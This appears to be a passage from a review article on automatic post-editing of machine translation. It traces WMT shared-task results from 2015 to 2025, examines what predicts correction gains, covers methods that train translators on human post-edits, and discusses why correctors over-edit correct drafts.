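The 2024 contest gave the same two teams a set of poor drafts and a set of mostly good ones. Each language had 7,000 triplets for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing, plus 2.5 million synthetic triplets. The organisers also supplied human quality ratings for the training and development drafts and encouraged teams to use quality estimation.

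One team came from the Portuguese research institute Instituto de Telecomunicações and the translation company Unbabel. It used xTower, a language model that explains a draft's errors before writing a new version. Several organisers worked at these two institutions, but they state that the team had no early access to the test data. The other team, from Huawei, fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B for Hindi. For Tamil, it trained a Transformer from scratch, first on ordinary translation and then on post-editing. Both teams then used a quality estimator to choose between the draft and the correction.

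| Language | Run | TER | COMET | Sentences changed (of 1,000) | Edit precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Unbabel team | 27.08 | 0.8646 | 965 | 85% |
| Hindi | Huawei, better run | 30.37 | 0.8514 | 952 | 80% |
| Hindi | Huawei, other run | 31.32 | 0.8517 | 665 | 86% |
| Hindi | untouched drafts | 46.36 | 0.8084 | – | – |
| Tamil | Huawei | 24.24 | 0.9186 | 48 | 58% |
| Tamil | Unbabel team | 24.54 | 0.9163 | 38 | 54% |
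| Tamil | untouched drafts | 24.71 | 0.9137 | – | – |

The Hindi gain of more than 19 points is the largest in the record, both in points and as a share of the drafts' error. For Tamil, neither team's TER differed significantly from the drafts'. Huawei's system changed only 48 Tamil sentences, bringing 25 closer to the human post-edit and moving 18 further away.

The Unbabel team's results are the most useful here because the team used xTower for both languages. Its system removed 42% of the error in Hindi but less than 1% in Tamil, and a difference in corrector design can't easily explain that gap. The drafts seem the most likely cause, though language and training data may also have contributed.

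### What predicts the size of the gain?

Over the years, the organisers have tested three possible reasons why some drafts were harder to improve than others: how repetitive the text was, how good the drafts were on average, and how the errors were spread across the drafts.

The case for repetition is that a corrector can reuse what it has learned only if the same errors come up again. If a software manual says "Click the OK button" on every page and the base system always gets it wrong, one correction in the training data could fix many sentences in the test. To measure this, the organisers compute a repetition rate. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, they find the share of distinct sequences that occur more than once, and then take the geometric mean:

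repetition rate = (r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄)^(1/4)

Here r₁ is the share for single words, r₂ for pairs, and so on. The early contests seemed to support this explanation. The 2015 news sentences had a repetition rate of 2.9% and nobody improved the drafts, while the German software texts of 2016 and 2017 had rates of about 7% and clear gains. But in 2018 the two sets of German drafts came from almost equally repetitive sources, at 7.14% and 7.11%, and the best gains were 6.24 and 0.38 points. English–Russian in 2019 had the highest rate, 18.25%, but nobody beat the baseline. The Wikipedia texts of 2020 had rates below 1% in English, yet they produced the largest gains up to that time. Repetition may help a corrector, but the repetition rate alone is a poor predictor of whether a contest will be easy.

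Draft quality correlates more closely with the gain from post-editing. For the contests up to 2022, Bhattacharyya and colleagues report a correlation of more than 0.83 between baseline TER and the best gain. Adding 2023 lowers it to 0.78, and adding Hindi and Tamil to the same calculation gives about 0.81.

However, that strong correlation comes mostly from three sets with very poor drafts: German and Chinese in 2020, and Hindi in 2024. For the other twelve sets, whose baselines lie between 15% and 27%, the correlation is only about 0.3. Part of the relationship is also built in, because a corrector can't take 19 points off a TER of 17%. Looking at the share of error removed avoids this, and it gives a clearer picture:

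- With a baseline of about 18% or lower, the best run never removed more than 5% of the error.
- With a baseline above 30%, it always removed at least 20%.
- Between 20% and 27%, the results ranged from –4% to 26%.

So average draft quality is informative mainly when it is very high or very low. It also depends on the measure. The Marathi drafts of 2023 were slightly better than those of 2022 by BLEU, where higher is better (70.66 against 67.55), but worse by TER.

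How errors are spread across sentences helps to explain the middle range. Two sets of drafts can both have a TER of 25% but need very different corrections. If every sentence needs a quarter of its words changed, a corrector has something to repair in each one. If three-quarters of the sentences are perfect and the rest need a new translation, any edit to the perfect ones can only do harm. The organisers suggest that the best drafts for post-editing have enough errors to fix but remain intelligible. They cite earlier research that found human post-editors start rewriting from scratch at a TER of about 40%.

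| Test set | How TER was spread among the drafts | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian 2019 | 63.5% of drafts between 0 and 10 | –3% |
| German 2019 | about 50% between 0 and 10 | 5% |
| German 2020 | about 55% between 15 and 45, about 7% perfect | 36% |
| Chinese 2020 | most between 40 and 85, under 1% perfect | 20% |
| Marathi 2023 | about 45% between 0 and 5, about 20% between 95 and 100 | –4% |
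| Hindi 2024 | roughly even | 42% |
| Tamil 2024 | about half between 0 and 5 | 2% |

Nearly half the drafts in both the 2023 Marathi set and the 2024 Tamil set needed almost no change, although each set's average TER looked promising for correctors. This fits the poor results. For Marathi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was how the errors were spread across drafts, since neither repetition nor average quality could explain a result below the baseline.

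The explanation has weaknesses. The organisers fitted it to the results after seeing them, and with so few contests it is hard to separate the effect of the spread of errors from the effects of language, subject and team strength. Every run also improved the Chinese drafts of 2020, although most of them lay beyond the 40% limit and so didn't match the organisers' ideal. Perhaps neural correctors can write a new translation where a human post-editor would give up on the draft. Huawei's system also had Google's version to draw on.

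### Correcting language models' translations in 2025

The 2025 task was the first in which large language models produced most of the drafts. The 6,000 drafts were split evenly, with 1,000 each for English to Chinese, Czech, Icelandic, Japanese, Russian and Ukrainian. They came from 38 systems, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The organisers chose drafts from all levels of quality, but most were good.

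In an example on WMT's task page, the source is "Come on, Tenuk, you've shapeshifted into a Thraki before!" The Icelandic draft has a quality score of 41, with a major error marked in its opening words and a minor one in the phrase for shapeshifting. The goal was to correct such drafts with as few changes as possible.

This contest had no human post-edits to compare the results with. Lavie and colleagues ranked the entries with COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that works without a reference translation:

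gain = COMETKiwi(source, correction) – COMETKiwi(source, draft)

Leaving the draft unchanged gives a gain of zero, which is the do-nothing baseline. The organisers added two more baselines, both using Google's Gemma 3 27B. One translated the source from scratch without using the draft, and the other edited the draft using automatic error marks.

The University of Surrey, the translation software company Phrase, and a team called Pacifico submitted six entries in total. The table lists all eight systems by average gain across the six languages.

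| System | Method | All six languages | Icelandic | Average of other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrey 1 | translates afresh and keeps the best-scoring version | +0.020 | +0.037 | +0.017 |
| Phrase 1 | OpenAI models improve fluency, with reasoning steps | +0.003 | +0.032 | –0.002 |
| Baseline | Gemma edits the draft using error marks | 0.000 | +0.007 | –0.001 |
| Baseline | Gemma translates from scratch | 0.000 | +0.008 | –0.002 |
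| Pacifico | xTower explains errors, Gemini 1.5 Pro corrects them | –0.006 | +0.019 | –0.011 |
| Phrase 3 | OpenAI models correct errors only | –0.006 | +0.027 | –0.013 |
| Phrase 2 | OpenAI models improve fluency | –0.010 | +0.025 | –0.016 |
| Surrey 2 | a language model refills the marked errors | –0.011 | –0.010 | –0.011 |

Only two of the six entries beat the unedited drafts on average, and without Icelandic, every entry except the winner lowered the average score. By comparison, the best Hindi run in 2024 raised COMET by 0.056, though on a version of the metric that uses references.

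Of the two Gemma baselines, the one given the draft and its error marks scored no better than the one that translated from scratch.

### Did the 2025 winner correct anything?

The winning system, described in *Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?* (Padmanabhan, 2025), chose between the draft and new translations instead of editing the draft. Up to six openly available language models translated each English source without seeing the draft. COMETKiwi scored these translations and the draft, and the system kept whichever scored highest. Of roughly 6,000 final outputs, 2,829 (about 47%) were the original drafts. The rest were new translations, 2,836 of them from TowerPlus-9B.

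The contest ranked its entries with the same COMETKiwi model. Because the draft was always among the candidates, the winner's score could not fall below zero on any sentence. The organisers also split the results into 160 batches, and this system came first in 157. That consistency is unsurprising for a system that used COMETKiwi to choose its answers, and it doesn't show that readers would prefer the new translations. Padmanabhan had no human evaluation and notes that the gains may not reflect real improvements. The method also takes a lot of computation, since several models have to translate every sentence and most of their translations are discarded.

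The organisers' second measure, the gain-to-edit ratio, divides the gain in COMETKiwi by the TER between the draft and the correction. A system that improves the score with few changes gets a high ratio. It should therefore be possible to work backwards and find out how much the winner changed:

TER = gain ÷ ratio = 0.020 ÷ 0.016 = 1.25

This would mean 125 edits for every 100 words, more than it would take to replace every word. But almost half the outputs were identical to the drafts and needed no edits, so the rest would have had to average about 240 edits per 100 words. That isn't credible for ordinary translations, so the official ratio can't be accepted as reported. Padmanabhan reports much smaller ratios. If these express TER in percent, they imply edit rates of 23% to 29% for Czech, Icelandic, Russian and Ukrainian, which is plausible for a system that replaced about half the drafts.

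Surrey's other entry followed the task's instructions much more closely. It cut out marked errors and had TowerPlus-9B fill the gaps. It changed far less text but finished last.

### Has the pattern repeated itself?

Lavie and colleagues think post-editing kept helping, though each kind of post-editor did well on the older generation of translation systems and struggled with its own. In their account, neural post-editors could improve phrase-based drafts but at first had trouble with neural ones. In 2024, post-editors based on large language models improved neural drafts, but they now have trouble with drafts from other large language models.

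A simpler explanation, which fits the full set of results better, is that correctors struggle to improve good drafts, whatever kind of system wrote them. Neural post-editors did improve neural drafts in 2020, even without Google's help, because those drafts were poor. In 2024 xTower, a large language model, made almost no difference to neural Tamil drafts, half of which were nearly perfect. The organisers also linked the larger gains in 2025 to languages with weaker drafts. Newer translation systems affect post-editing mainly by producing fewer poor drafts.

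The 2025 contest is also weaker evidence than the earlier ones. Its scores came from one automatic metric, without human post-edits or human ratings of the corrections, and other metrics ranked the entries differently. Some of the correctors were small models correcting drafts from much larger ones. A strong new model correcting an older model's translations might do better, but no later contest has tested this because WMT dropped the correction task in 2026.

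## Why do the gains shrink, and is it better to improve the base system?

A corrector helps when it repairs a flawed draft, but it can also damage a flawless one. As the base system improves, there are fewer flawed drafts to repair and more flawless ones to damage, so a corrector whose skill stays the same would help less. A short calculation, which is not from the literature, shows how careful the corrector has to be.

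### The break-even point

Let *q* be the share of drafts that are flawless and *f* the chance that the corrector damages one of them. Let *r* be the net chance of improving a flawed draft, meaning the chance of making it better minus the chance of making it worse. If damaging one draft costs as much as improving another gains, the average gain per draft is

gain = r(1 – q) – fq

and the corrector helps only if

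f < r(1 – q) ÷ q

*Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues, 2018) gives the share of flawless drafts in three test sets. The table shows the formula's results for those three shares and for a hypothetical base system with 99% flawless drafts, assuming *r* is 0.3 in every case.

| Drafts | Flawless (q) | Highest tolerable f |
|---|---|---|
| English–German 2018, phrase-based | 15.0% | no limit |
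| English–German 2018, neural | 25.2% | 0.89 |
| German–English 2017, phrase-based | 45.0% | 0.37 |
| Imaginary, nearly perfect | 99.0% | 0.003 |

For the first set, the formula gives a limit of 1.7. No probability can exceed 1, so the corrector could damage every flawless draft and still do more good than harm. With the nearly perfect system, only ten of 1,000 drafts are flawed. The corrector improves a net three of those, so it breaks even if it damages three of the other 990. If damaging a draft does three times as much harm as improving one does good, each limit falls to a third of its value. For the 2017 drafts, that means a fall from 0.37 to 0.12.

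A limit of 0.89 is very lenient, yet the best corrector removed only 2% of the error in the 2018 neural drafts. So the number of flawless drafts can't fully explain the small gain. The contest's counts suggest that *r* was far below 0.3.

The winning system on the neural drafts improved 131 of 1,023 sentences and worsened 77. About 257 of the drafts were flawless, which leaves 766 flawed. Chatterjee and colleagues do not report how many of the 77 had been flawless, so *r* and *f* can only be given as ranges. If all 77 had been flawless, *r* was 131 ÷ 766, or 17%, and *f* was 30%. If none had been, *r* was 7% and *f* was zero. On the phrase-based drafts, the best system improved 1,111 of 2,000 sentences and worsened 331, which puts *r* between 46% and 64%.

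The correctors were therefore much worse at repairing flawed neural drafts, and they also had fewer of them to repair. Chatterjee and colleagues point to the smaller training set, which had about 13,400 human-corrected triplets for the neural drafts, compared with 28,000 for the phrase-based ones. The errors also differed. Neural systems make fewer mistakes in word order, so a larger share of their errors are in word choice, which correctors may fix less reliably. Moving words made up about 10% of the correctors' edits to the phrase-based drafts, but only about 2.5% of the edits to the neural drafts in four of the five main entries. The fifth moved words far more often and finished last.

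One of that team's runs worsened 430 sentences and improved 51. Only 257 drafts were flawless, so at least 173 of the worsened ones were flawed, and the run's *r* was negative. Even if it had left every flawless draft alone, it would still have worsened more sentences than it improved.

The neural drafts could still be improved. Human raters gave them an average of 90.2 out of 100, compared with 91.1 for the best corrector's output and 96.1 for the human post-edits. No corrector's score differed significantly from that of the drafts.

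### The case against correctors

Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz won the phrase-based half of the 2018 contest. In the neural half, they finished second, 0.04 TER points behind the winner, with a system they had trained for only about a day. The neural results led them to suppose that if somebody had put as much effort into the neural base system as the teams had put into their post-editors, no entry, including their own, would have beaten it.

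Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz's main evidence was a kind of error made by the contest's base system. Neural translation systems split rare words into pieces so they can handle a large vocabulary with a limited list of units, and this system sometimes joined pieces into words that don't exist. The post-editor was good at repairing these, and they thought most of their improvement probably came from such repairs. But a better-designed base system could easily have avoided the errors. They suggested the result might mark "the end of neural automatic post-editing" for strong neural systems whose developers had already adapted them to the subject of the text.

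This was a hypothesis, since they did not build the better base system. To test it fairly, they proposed that the organisers release the base system's training data and let ordinary translation systems compete with post-editors. They also suggested that the contest move to general-purpose online systems. Two years later it switched to generic systems, and the gains were much larger.

The 2018 results allow a rough comparison between correcting a system's output and improving the system itself. Measured against independent reference translations, the phrase-based drafts had a TER of 48.33%, which the best post-editor in the contest lowered to 42.66%. The unedited neural drafts had a TER of 42.24%. The small gap between 42.66% and 42.24% means little because the two test sets differed in size, but the newer base system without correction did about as well as the older one with the best post-editor.

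### More human corrections

Two years later, Chollampatt and colleagues suspected instead that post-editing systems did poorly on neural drafts because they had been trained on too few human corrections. The contests supplied fewer than 25,000 triplets for neural drafts. Teams added millions of synthetic ones, but these do not show how a person would fix the base system's mistakes.

The researchers worked at Rakuten, whose video service Viki translates subtitles by machine and lets volunteers correct them. From these corrections they collected 161,000 English–German triplets and set aside 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing. The base system specialised in subtitles and was strong for its time. On a separate set of subtitles it scored 46.83 BLEU, against 40.96 for Google Translate and 38.78 for Microsoft Translator.

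They trained three post-editors. Two were Transformers of different sizes that started from random weights, and the third was the BERT model of Correia and Martins.

| | BLEU (higher is better) | TER (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched drafts | 61.88 | 28.06 |
| Smaller Transformer | 62.26 | 25.94 |
| Larger Transformer | 61.62 | 26.14 |
| BERT model | 64.53 | 23.72 |

The BERT model removed about 15% of the drafts' measured error. Five professional translators then rated how well each version kept the meaning of the English, on a scale from 1 to 5. The drafts averaged 3.4, the automatic corrections 3.9 and the human post-edits 4.3. Each translator rated the corrections at least half a point higher than the drafts.

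These ratings cover only the 2,815 test sentences in which the post-editor changed more than punctuation, spacing or capitals. Counting the other 7,185 as unchanged brings the average gain over the whole test set to about 0.14 points. Agreement between the raters was moderate.

Some corrections restored missing content. For "Let's go back to the resort and we'll talk it out", the draft left out the resort and the post-editor put it back. Other sentences needed context that the post-editor didn't have. In "Before coming, City Master negotiated with me", the English omits who was coming. The draft had "he" and the post-editor changed it to "we", but the correct pronoun was "I".

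The gains depended heavily on the number of corrections used for training. Chollampatt and colleagues trained the BERT model on samples of different sizes, drawing three random samples for each size. With about as many triplets as the 2018 contest had supplied for neural drafts, the model lowered BLEU and barely improved TER. With 25,000, its output scored slightly higher in BLEU than the untouched drafts, and with 50,000 it gained about another point. The gains slowed after 100,000. A team with only the contest's human triplets could easily have concluded that automatic post-editing couldn't improve neural drafts.

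Synthetic triplets were not a substitute for human corrections. Chollampatt and colleagues built 5.6 million of them from other subtitles, with drafts from the same base system and existing translations as the post-edits. Training a model on these alone raised TER from 28.06% to 32.78%, and training on a general collection of 5.3 million synthetic triplets raised it to 31.95%. Adding the synthetic subtitles to the human corrections lowered TER slightly, from 23.72% to 23.41%.

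The human corrections did not carry over to other subjects either. On the 2018 neural translations of software texts, the model trained on subtitle corrections raised TER from 16.84% to 39.30%. The best mixture of subtitle and software corrections lowered it to 16.62%, an improvement of 0.22 points. Adding more than 140,000 corrections therefore made the drafts behind the 2018 claim only slightly easier to improve.

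The benefit also depended on the quality of each draft. When Chollampatt and colleagues divided the development set into ten groups by TER, the post-editor improved the worst drafts most and degraded the group with a TER of 10% or less. They concluded that post-editing would stay useful until base systems reach that level on most sentences. Even their specialised system had not reached it.

This is good evidence that earlier post-editors had too little training, but it does not settle the 2018 claim. Chollampatt and colleagues treated the subtitle system as a black box and did not retrain it on the same corrections. Each correction is also a translation of an English subtitle, so the base system could have learned from it too.

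### What extra information does a corrector have?

The draft contains no information that the base system lacks, because the base system wrote it. It can still give a corrector some of what the base system learned in training, which is why the 2016 combination of networks did far better with the drafts than without them. To improve on the base system, a corrector needs something else, such as examples of that system's mistakes, texts on the right subject, a list of required terms or more computing time. When Simard and colleagues trained a translation system and a post-editor on the same job advertisements with the same software, the post-editor changed nothing.

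In *Online Neural Automatic Post-editing for Neural Machine Translation*, Negri, Turchi and colleagues (2018) tested this by giving the base system more and more of the information that a corrector might have. They translated software texts from English to Italian with four versions of one system. The generic version was trained on 103 million sentence pairs covering many subjects. The specialised version was trained further on 416,000 pairs from the same translation project as the test. The other two were copies of these that kept learning during the test from a translator's corrections of earlier sentences.

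They corrected each version's drafts with two post-editors. Both had trained on 6.6 million general synthetic triplets, but one stayed fixed and the other kept learning during the test. For each new draft, the learning post-editor did the following:

1. It searched the triplets already processed for the one most similar to the new source and draft.
2. If the match was close enough, it trained briefly on that triplet.
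3. It corrected the draft.
4. It trained briefly on the human version of the sentence and stored the new triplet for later searches.

These are the BLEU scores:

| Base system | Untouched drafts | Fixed post-editor | Learning post-editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 40.3 | 39.0 | 47.1 |
| Generic, learning | 45.6 | 41.9 | 48.1 |
| Specialised | 52.1 | 45.5 | 53.5 |
| Specialised, learning | 55.0 | 47.4 | 54.8 |

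The fixed post-editor had no information about the subject and made every set of drafts worse. The damage grew from 1.3 points for the weakest base system to 7.6 for the strongest. The learning post-editor improved the first three sets but not the fourth, where the 0.2-point difference was not significant.

Rows one and three also show that feedback was better used for post-editing when the base system was generic, and for updating the base system when it was specialised. With the generic system, feedback raised BLEU by 6.8 points through the post-editor and by 5.3 through the base system. With the specialised system, it added only 1.4 points through the post-editor and 2.9 through the base system.

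Specialising the base system had a larger effect than any correction. Without a post-editor, the specialised system scored four points higher than the best result from correcting either generic system. The comparison is unequal, though, because the post-editors never received the 416,000 specialised sentence pairs. The feedback was also artificial, since Negri and colleagues used existing translations instead of real corrections.

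They concluded that to make post-editing useless, a translation agency needed a large collection of translations on its subject, access to the inner workings of the translation engine, and the computers to retrain it. Few agencies had all three in 2018. For an agency that does, these results favour improving the base system instead.

### Glossaries and larger models

A glossary is a clear example of outside information. However skilled a model is in general, it can't work out that a company always wants one particular word for "account". In a 2026 shared task organised by SIGTURK, a research group for Turkic languages, a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters beat OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.2 at post-editing with a glossary. Training for the task evidently mattered more there than broad ability.

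Modern translation models can take a glossary in their prompt, so using one does not require a separate corrector. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (2025) compares translations made with no terms, with the proper terms and with random ones, and concludes in its subtitle that terminology is useful "especially for good MTs" (machine translation systems). The value of a glossary therefore need not shrink as the base system improves, unlike the value of general correction.

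Extra information also doesn't help if the corrector can't use it. For example, Kim and Kim supplied whole documents and got little or no benefit.

A large language model can have broader training than the system it corrects. *LangMark* (2025) tested several models on the output of a neural translation system, with twenty worked examples in each prompt. Of the closed models, only GPT-4o consistently improved the drafts, doing so in every language except Portuguese. It helped most in Japanese and Russian, where the drafts needed the most editing.

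If the same model translates and corrects, it has no new information, only a second chance to use what it has. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, had nine language models translate long literary texts and then revise their own translations up to four times. An automatic judge scored the results from 0 to 100. These are the gains after four rounds of sentence-by-sentence revision:

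| Model | First translation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | +3.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.2 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 | +2.8 |

Gains are mostly smaller when the first translation is better. The last row is an exception, though it is consistent with the break-even formula. Qwen2.5-14B's first translations left plenty to repair, but it was also the smallest model in the study, so its *r* was probably low.

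Revision improved style more than meaning. In a human comparison, 98% of preferences for fluency went to the revised version, while preferences for faithfulness to the source were mixed. In the automatic scores, DeepSeek-V3's revisions gained 2.6 points in fluency and lost 0.2 in accuracy. When DeepSeek-V3 revised without the source, fluency still rose by 2.0 points but accuracy fell by 3.8. Tan and colleagues also varied the strength of the translator and the corrector separately. They found that the corrector's own ability limits how good the result can be, so a weak model can do little to improve a strong model's translation.

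### Putting the corrections into the base system

An owner who can retrain the base system can train it directly on human corrections. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) describes training a language model to translate using the WMT post-editing data. One method trained the model to imitate the post-edits. Others treated each triplet as a comparison in which the post-edit was a better translation than the draft.

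Good drafts are a problem here too. Post-editors left 5,263 of the 9,290 English–Russian training examples unchanged, and comparing two identical texts gives no information about which is better. As the base system improves, post-editors find a larger share of drafts correct, leaving fewer corrections for training either a corrector or a better translator.

Corrections also go out of date. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, which had many human post-edits of drafts from earlier translation systems. The newer model, GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters, produced better translations than most of those post-edits before it was trained on them, because the post-editors had kept much of the older systems' wording. But the post-edits were still better in a few respects, mainly in following the company's style guide.

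Training the new model to copy the post-edits would teach it their weaknesses as well. The usual alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. It can do this by making an inferior post-edit more likely. Dhaipule and colleagues changed the training in three ways:

- It pushes down the probability of both the old draft and the post-edit, but the draft's further, so the model learns from the difference without copying either.
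- It adds a penalty whenever the model becomes less likely to produce its own earlier translation.
- It limits how far the model's predictions can drift at each word, as well as over the whole sentence.

They measured the share of segments that passed seven automatic checks, including accuracy, terminology, style and fluency. For English–Hindi, copying the post-edits raised this share by 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4, which is within the noise. The new method raised it by 14.9 points. None of its three changes gave a clear gain alone, though the first two together gave 7.4 points. For English–Turkish, where nobody had filtered the post-edits for useful style changes, the gain was 4.6 points.

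Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a similar gain of 13.8 points. The share of segments that passed on accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points in their review and by 5.4 in the automatic check. So the old corrections improved the style of a stronger model's translations but made them somewhat less accurate.

A corrector trained on the same old post-edits would have much the same problem, because it would learn to fix mistakes that the new system no longer makes.

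### Training a translator by having it post-edit

Some recent systems use one model to both translate and post-edit. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) describes a model that translates a document in chunks. A quality estimator then scores every segment, and the same model post-edits those with low scores. For *North Small Translate* (2026), a stronger language model corrected drafts from an internal translation system. The corrected drafts gave the new translator better training examples, and it also learned to repair drafts itself.

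*PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses post-editing to decide which drafts the translator should learn from. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce those that scored well. In the version it uses, called GRPO, an output has scored well if its score is above the average for a group of outputs from the same input. With only a few outputs per group, this average is noisy, especially for translation, where two attempts at one sentence can differ a lot.

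For each source sentence, the model writes eight drafts and then eight post-edits of each draft, 72 texts in all. Each post-edit's score is the sum of its COMETKiwi score and a measure of its overlap with a reference translation. Leaving a draft unchanged earns zero if its estimated quality is below 0.95, so the model can't collect an easy score by copying a mediocre draft. The score for draft *i* is the average score of its own post-edits:

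R(draft i) = [R(post-edit i,1) + … + R(post-edit i,8)] ÷ 8

This rewards drafts that are easy to repair, as well as drafts that are already good. In a Finnish example about food waste, one draft scored 1.28 on its own, and another, which had a misspelled word, scored 0.91. Post-edits of the second draft often fixed the word, while at least one post-edit of the first added a new error. The averages used for training were much closer, at 1.23 for the first draft and 1.18 for the second.

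The post-edits also provide a steadier yardstick. Their scores vary partly because the drafts differ and partly because the post-edits of one draft differ from each other:

total variance = average variance within each draft's post-edits + variance between the drafts' averages

The method compares each post-edit only with other post-edits of the same draft, which removes the second term. Shen and colleagues therefore weighted post-editing eight times as heavily as translation in training. With equal weights, the COMETKiwi score was 3.9 points lower at the same stage of training.

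They compared the method with MT-R1-Zero, an existing method that applies reinforcement learning to translation only. Both methods started from Qwen3-8B, used the same 6,000 to 7,000 sentence pairs per language and produced 72 outputs per sentence. The table shows results on news and other texts from WMT 2024. The second measure, xCOMET, is a version of COMET that neither method used in training.

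| | Finnish, COMETKiwi | Finnish, xCOMET | Turkish, COMETKiwi | Turkish, xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 51.92 | 58.15 | 59.25 | 63.04 |
| Translation-only training | 62.16 | 69.79 | 63.96 | 68.98 |
| Training with post-editing | 67.90 | 76.49 | 68.14 | 73.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.00 | 85.87 | 68.13 | 77.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.26 | 87.83 | 69.45 | 77.87 |

The model trained with post-editing beat the translation-only model in both languages. In Turkish it also matched the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 on COMETKiwi, but COMETKiwi was part of the score used to train the smaller model. On xCOMET it was still more than four points behind.

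Training on post-editing made the model better at translation itself, so the second pass over each sentence doesn't fully explain the better scores. In a smaller Finnish experiment, Shen and colleagues scored the model's first drafts without any post-editing. These drafts still beat the translation-only model's output, even though only eight drafts per sentence had contributed directly to translation training, compared with 72 for the translation-only model.

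The advantage was much smaller where the model already knew the languages well. For Chinese–English, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with post-editing scored slightly lower on COMETKiwi than its rival. Gemini 3 Pro, used as a judge, preferred the model trained with post-editing in 459 cases and the rival in 453, compared with 540 and 310 for English–Finnish. Shen and colleagues tested only small models, mostly with little training data, and do not know whether the method would help a strong translator or work for tasks such as mathematics and programming.

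## Why do post-editors change text that was already right?

Nearly half the drafts in the 2023 English–Marathi contest needed almost no change, so a corrector could easily do harm by editing too freely. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared the TER of all 1,000 test sentences before and after each entry's corrections:

| Entry | Changed | Improved | Worsened | Same TER | Edit precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
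| Huawei and Xiamen University (late) | 244 | 110 | 102 | 32 | 51.9% |
| Korea University | 374 | 153 | 165 | 56 | 48.1% |
| GPT-3.5, corrections only | 931 | 187 | 709 | 35 | 20.9% |
| GPT-3.5, corrections with reasons | 989 | 193 | 777 | 19 | 19.9% |

For Korea University, which had the best official run, the calculation is

edit precision = 153 ÷ (153 + 165) = 48.1%

Its changes therefore did harm slightly more often than good. GPT-3.5 changed almost every sentence and made about four in five of them worse by TER. But professional translators scored its run with reasons at 64.79 out of 100 on average, only about a point below the unedited drafts. Much of the measured damage was probably harmless rewording, which TER counts as error.

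The winners of the three previous contests had much higher edit precision, at 69.0% in 2020, 53.96% in 2021 and 69.49% in 2022. The 2020 figure understates the difference because it divides the 625 improved sentences by all 905 that the winner changed, whereas the 2023 formula would give 625 ÷ (625 + 177), or 77.9%. The 2020 drafts were also easier to improve, since very few were perfect.

### Do the training examples teach too much editing?

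A corrector learns from its training triplets how much to change, and synthetic triplets usually contain far more changes than a human post-editor would make. In the 10 million synthetic triplets that Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz produced for the 2016 contest, the average TER between draft and post-edit was 42.0%, compared with 26.2% in the human triplets. They selected the synthetic triplets that most resembled human ones in length and types of edit. The strictest selection had an average TER of 25.3% but kept only about 5% of the data.

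*Giving the Old a Fresh Spin* (2025) attributes over-editing mainly to synthetic triplets far outnumbering human ones. *Advancing Semi-Supervised Learning for Automatic Post-Editing* (2022) proposes comparing how far the draft is from its post-edit in each synthetic triplet with the average for human triplets. If the difference is unusually large, a program replaces the draft with a copy of the post-edit that contains a few artificial errors.

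Some evidence supports this explanation. In Korea University's preliminary experiments on the 2020 to 2022 contest data, removing the triplets that needed the most editing improved the results. But synthetic data can't be the whole cause. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) trained correctors for Sinhala, one of Sri Lanka's official languages, on human corrections alone, and the correctors still spoiled good text.

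Models may also learn to over-edit from human post-edits. The Sinhala post-editors were allowed to improve the style as well as fix errors. In a sample of 200 literary sentences, 49.5% of their edits changed the style or reworded a sentence whose meaning was already right. GPT-5.2 classified the edits, and three native speakers checked half of the sample.

Wijesiri and colleagues tested this by removing the style changes and complete rewordings from the training data. The retrained corrector did no better than one trained on a random selection of the same size. Wikipedia articles had nearly the same share of such edits (48.0%), yet a corrector trained on them made mostly helpful changes. Wijesiri and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is inconsistency, with post-editors changing a phrase in one sentence and leaving a similar one alone in another. They present this as a hypothesis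 because their evidence is only correlational.

### Does writing the whole sentence again cause over-editing?

Most correctors write out the entire sentence, including the parts that were right, so they can make a needless change at any word. In an example from Chatterjee's own experiments, the source is "All values, even primitive values, are objects."

| | German text | Edits needed | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
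| Draft | alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, handelt es sich um Objekte. | 4 | 31% |
| Corrector | Alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, sind Objekte. | 8 | 62% |
| Reference | Bei allen Werten, auch Grundwerten, handelt es sich um Objekte. | – | – |

The German draft is ungrammatical because "handelt es sich um" needs "bei" and different word endings. The reference translation makes those changes, but the post-editor replaced the whole phrase with "sind" ("are"). The new sentence is correct German, but the change doubled the translation edit rate (TER), which measures how much editing the output needs to match the reference, and Chatterjee counts it as over-correction.

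Vu and Haffari's comparison of edit prediction with rewriting supports this explanation for models with little training. But Correia and Martins's BERT model did even better, although it rewrote whole sentences. Rewriting makes needless changes possible, but a well-trained model can learn to copy the text that was already right.

### Do language models impose their own style?

A prompted language model usually hasn't learned how much of a translation post-editors change, so it may edit the text towards the translation it would have written itself. GPT-4 did this in Raunak and colleagues' English–Chinese test.

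Telling a model to make few changes may not prevent unnecessary edits. Wijesiri and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to copy correct drafts exactly, leave style alone and "make the MINIMUM number of changes needed", but its edits still raised TER from 28.82% to 37.51% on 200 literary sentences.

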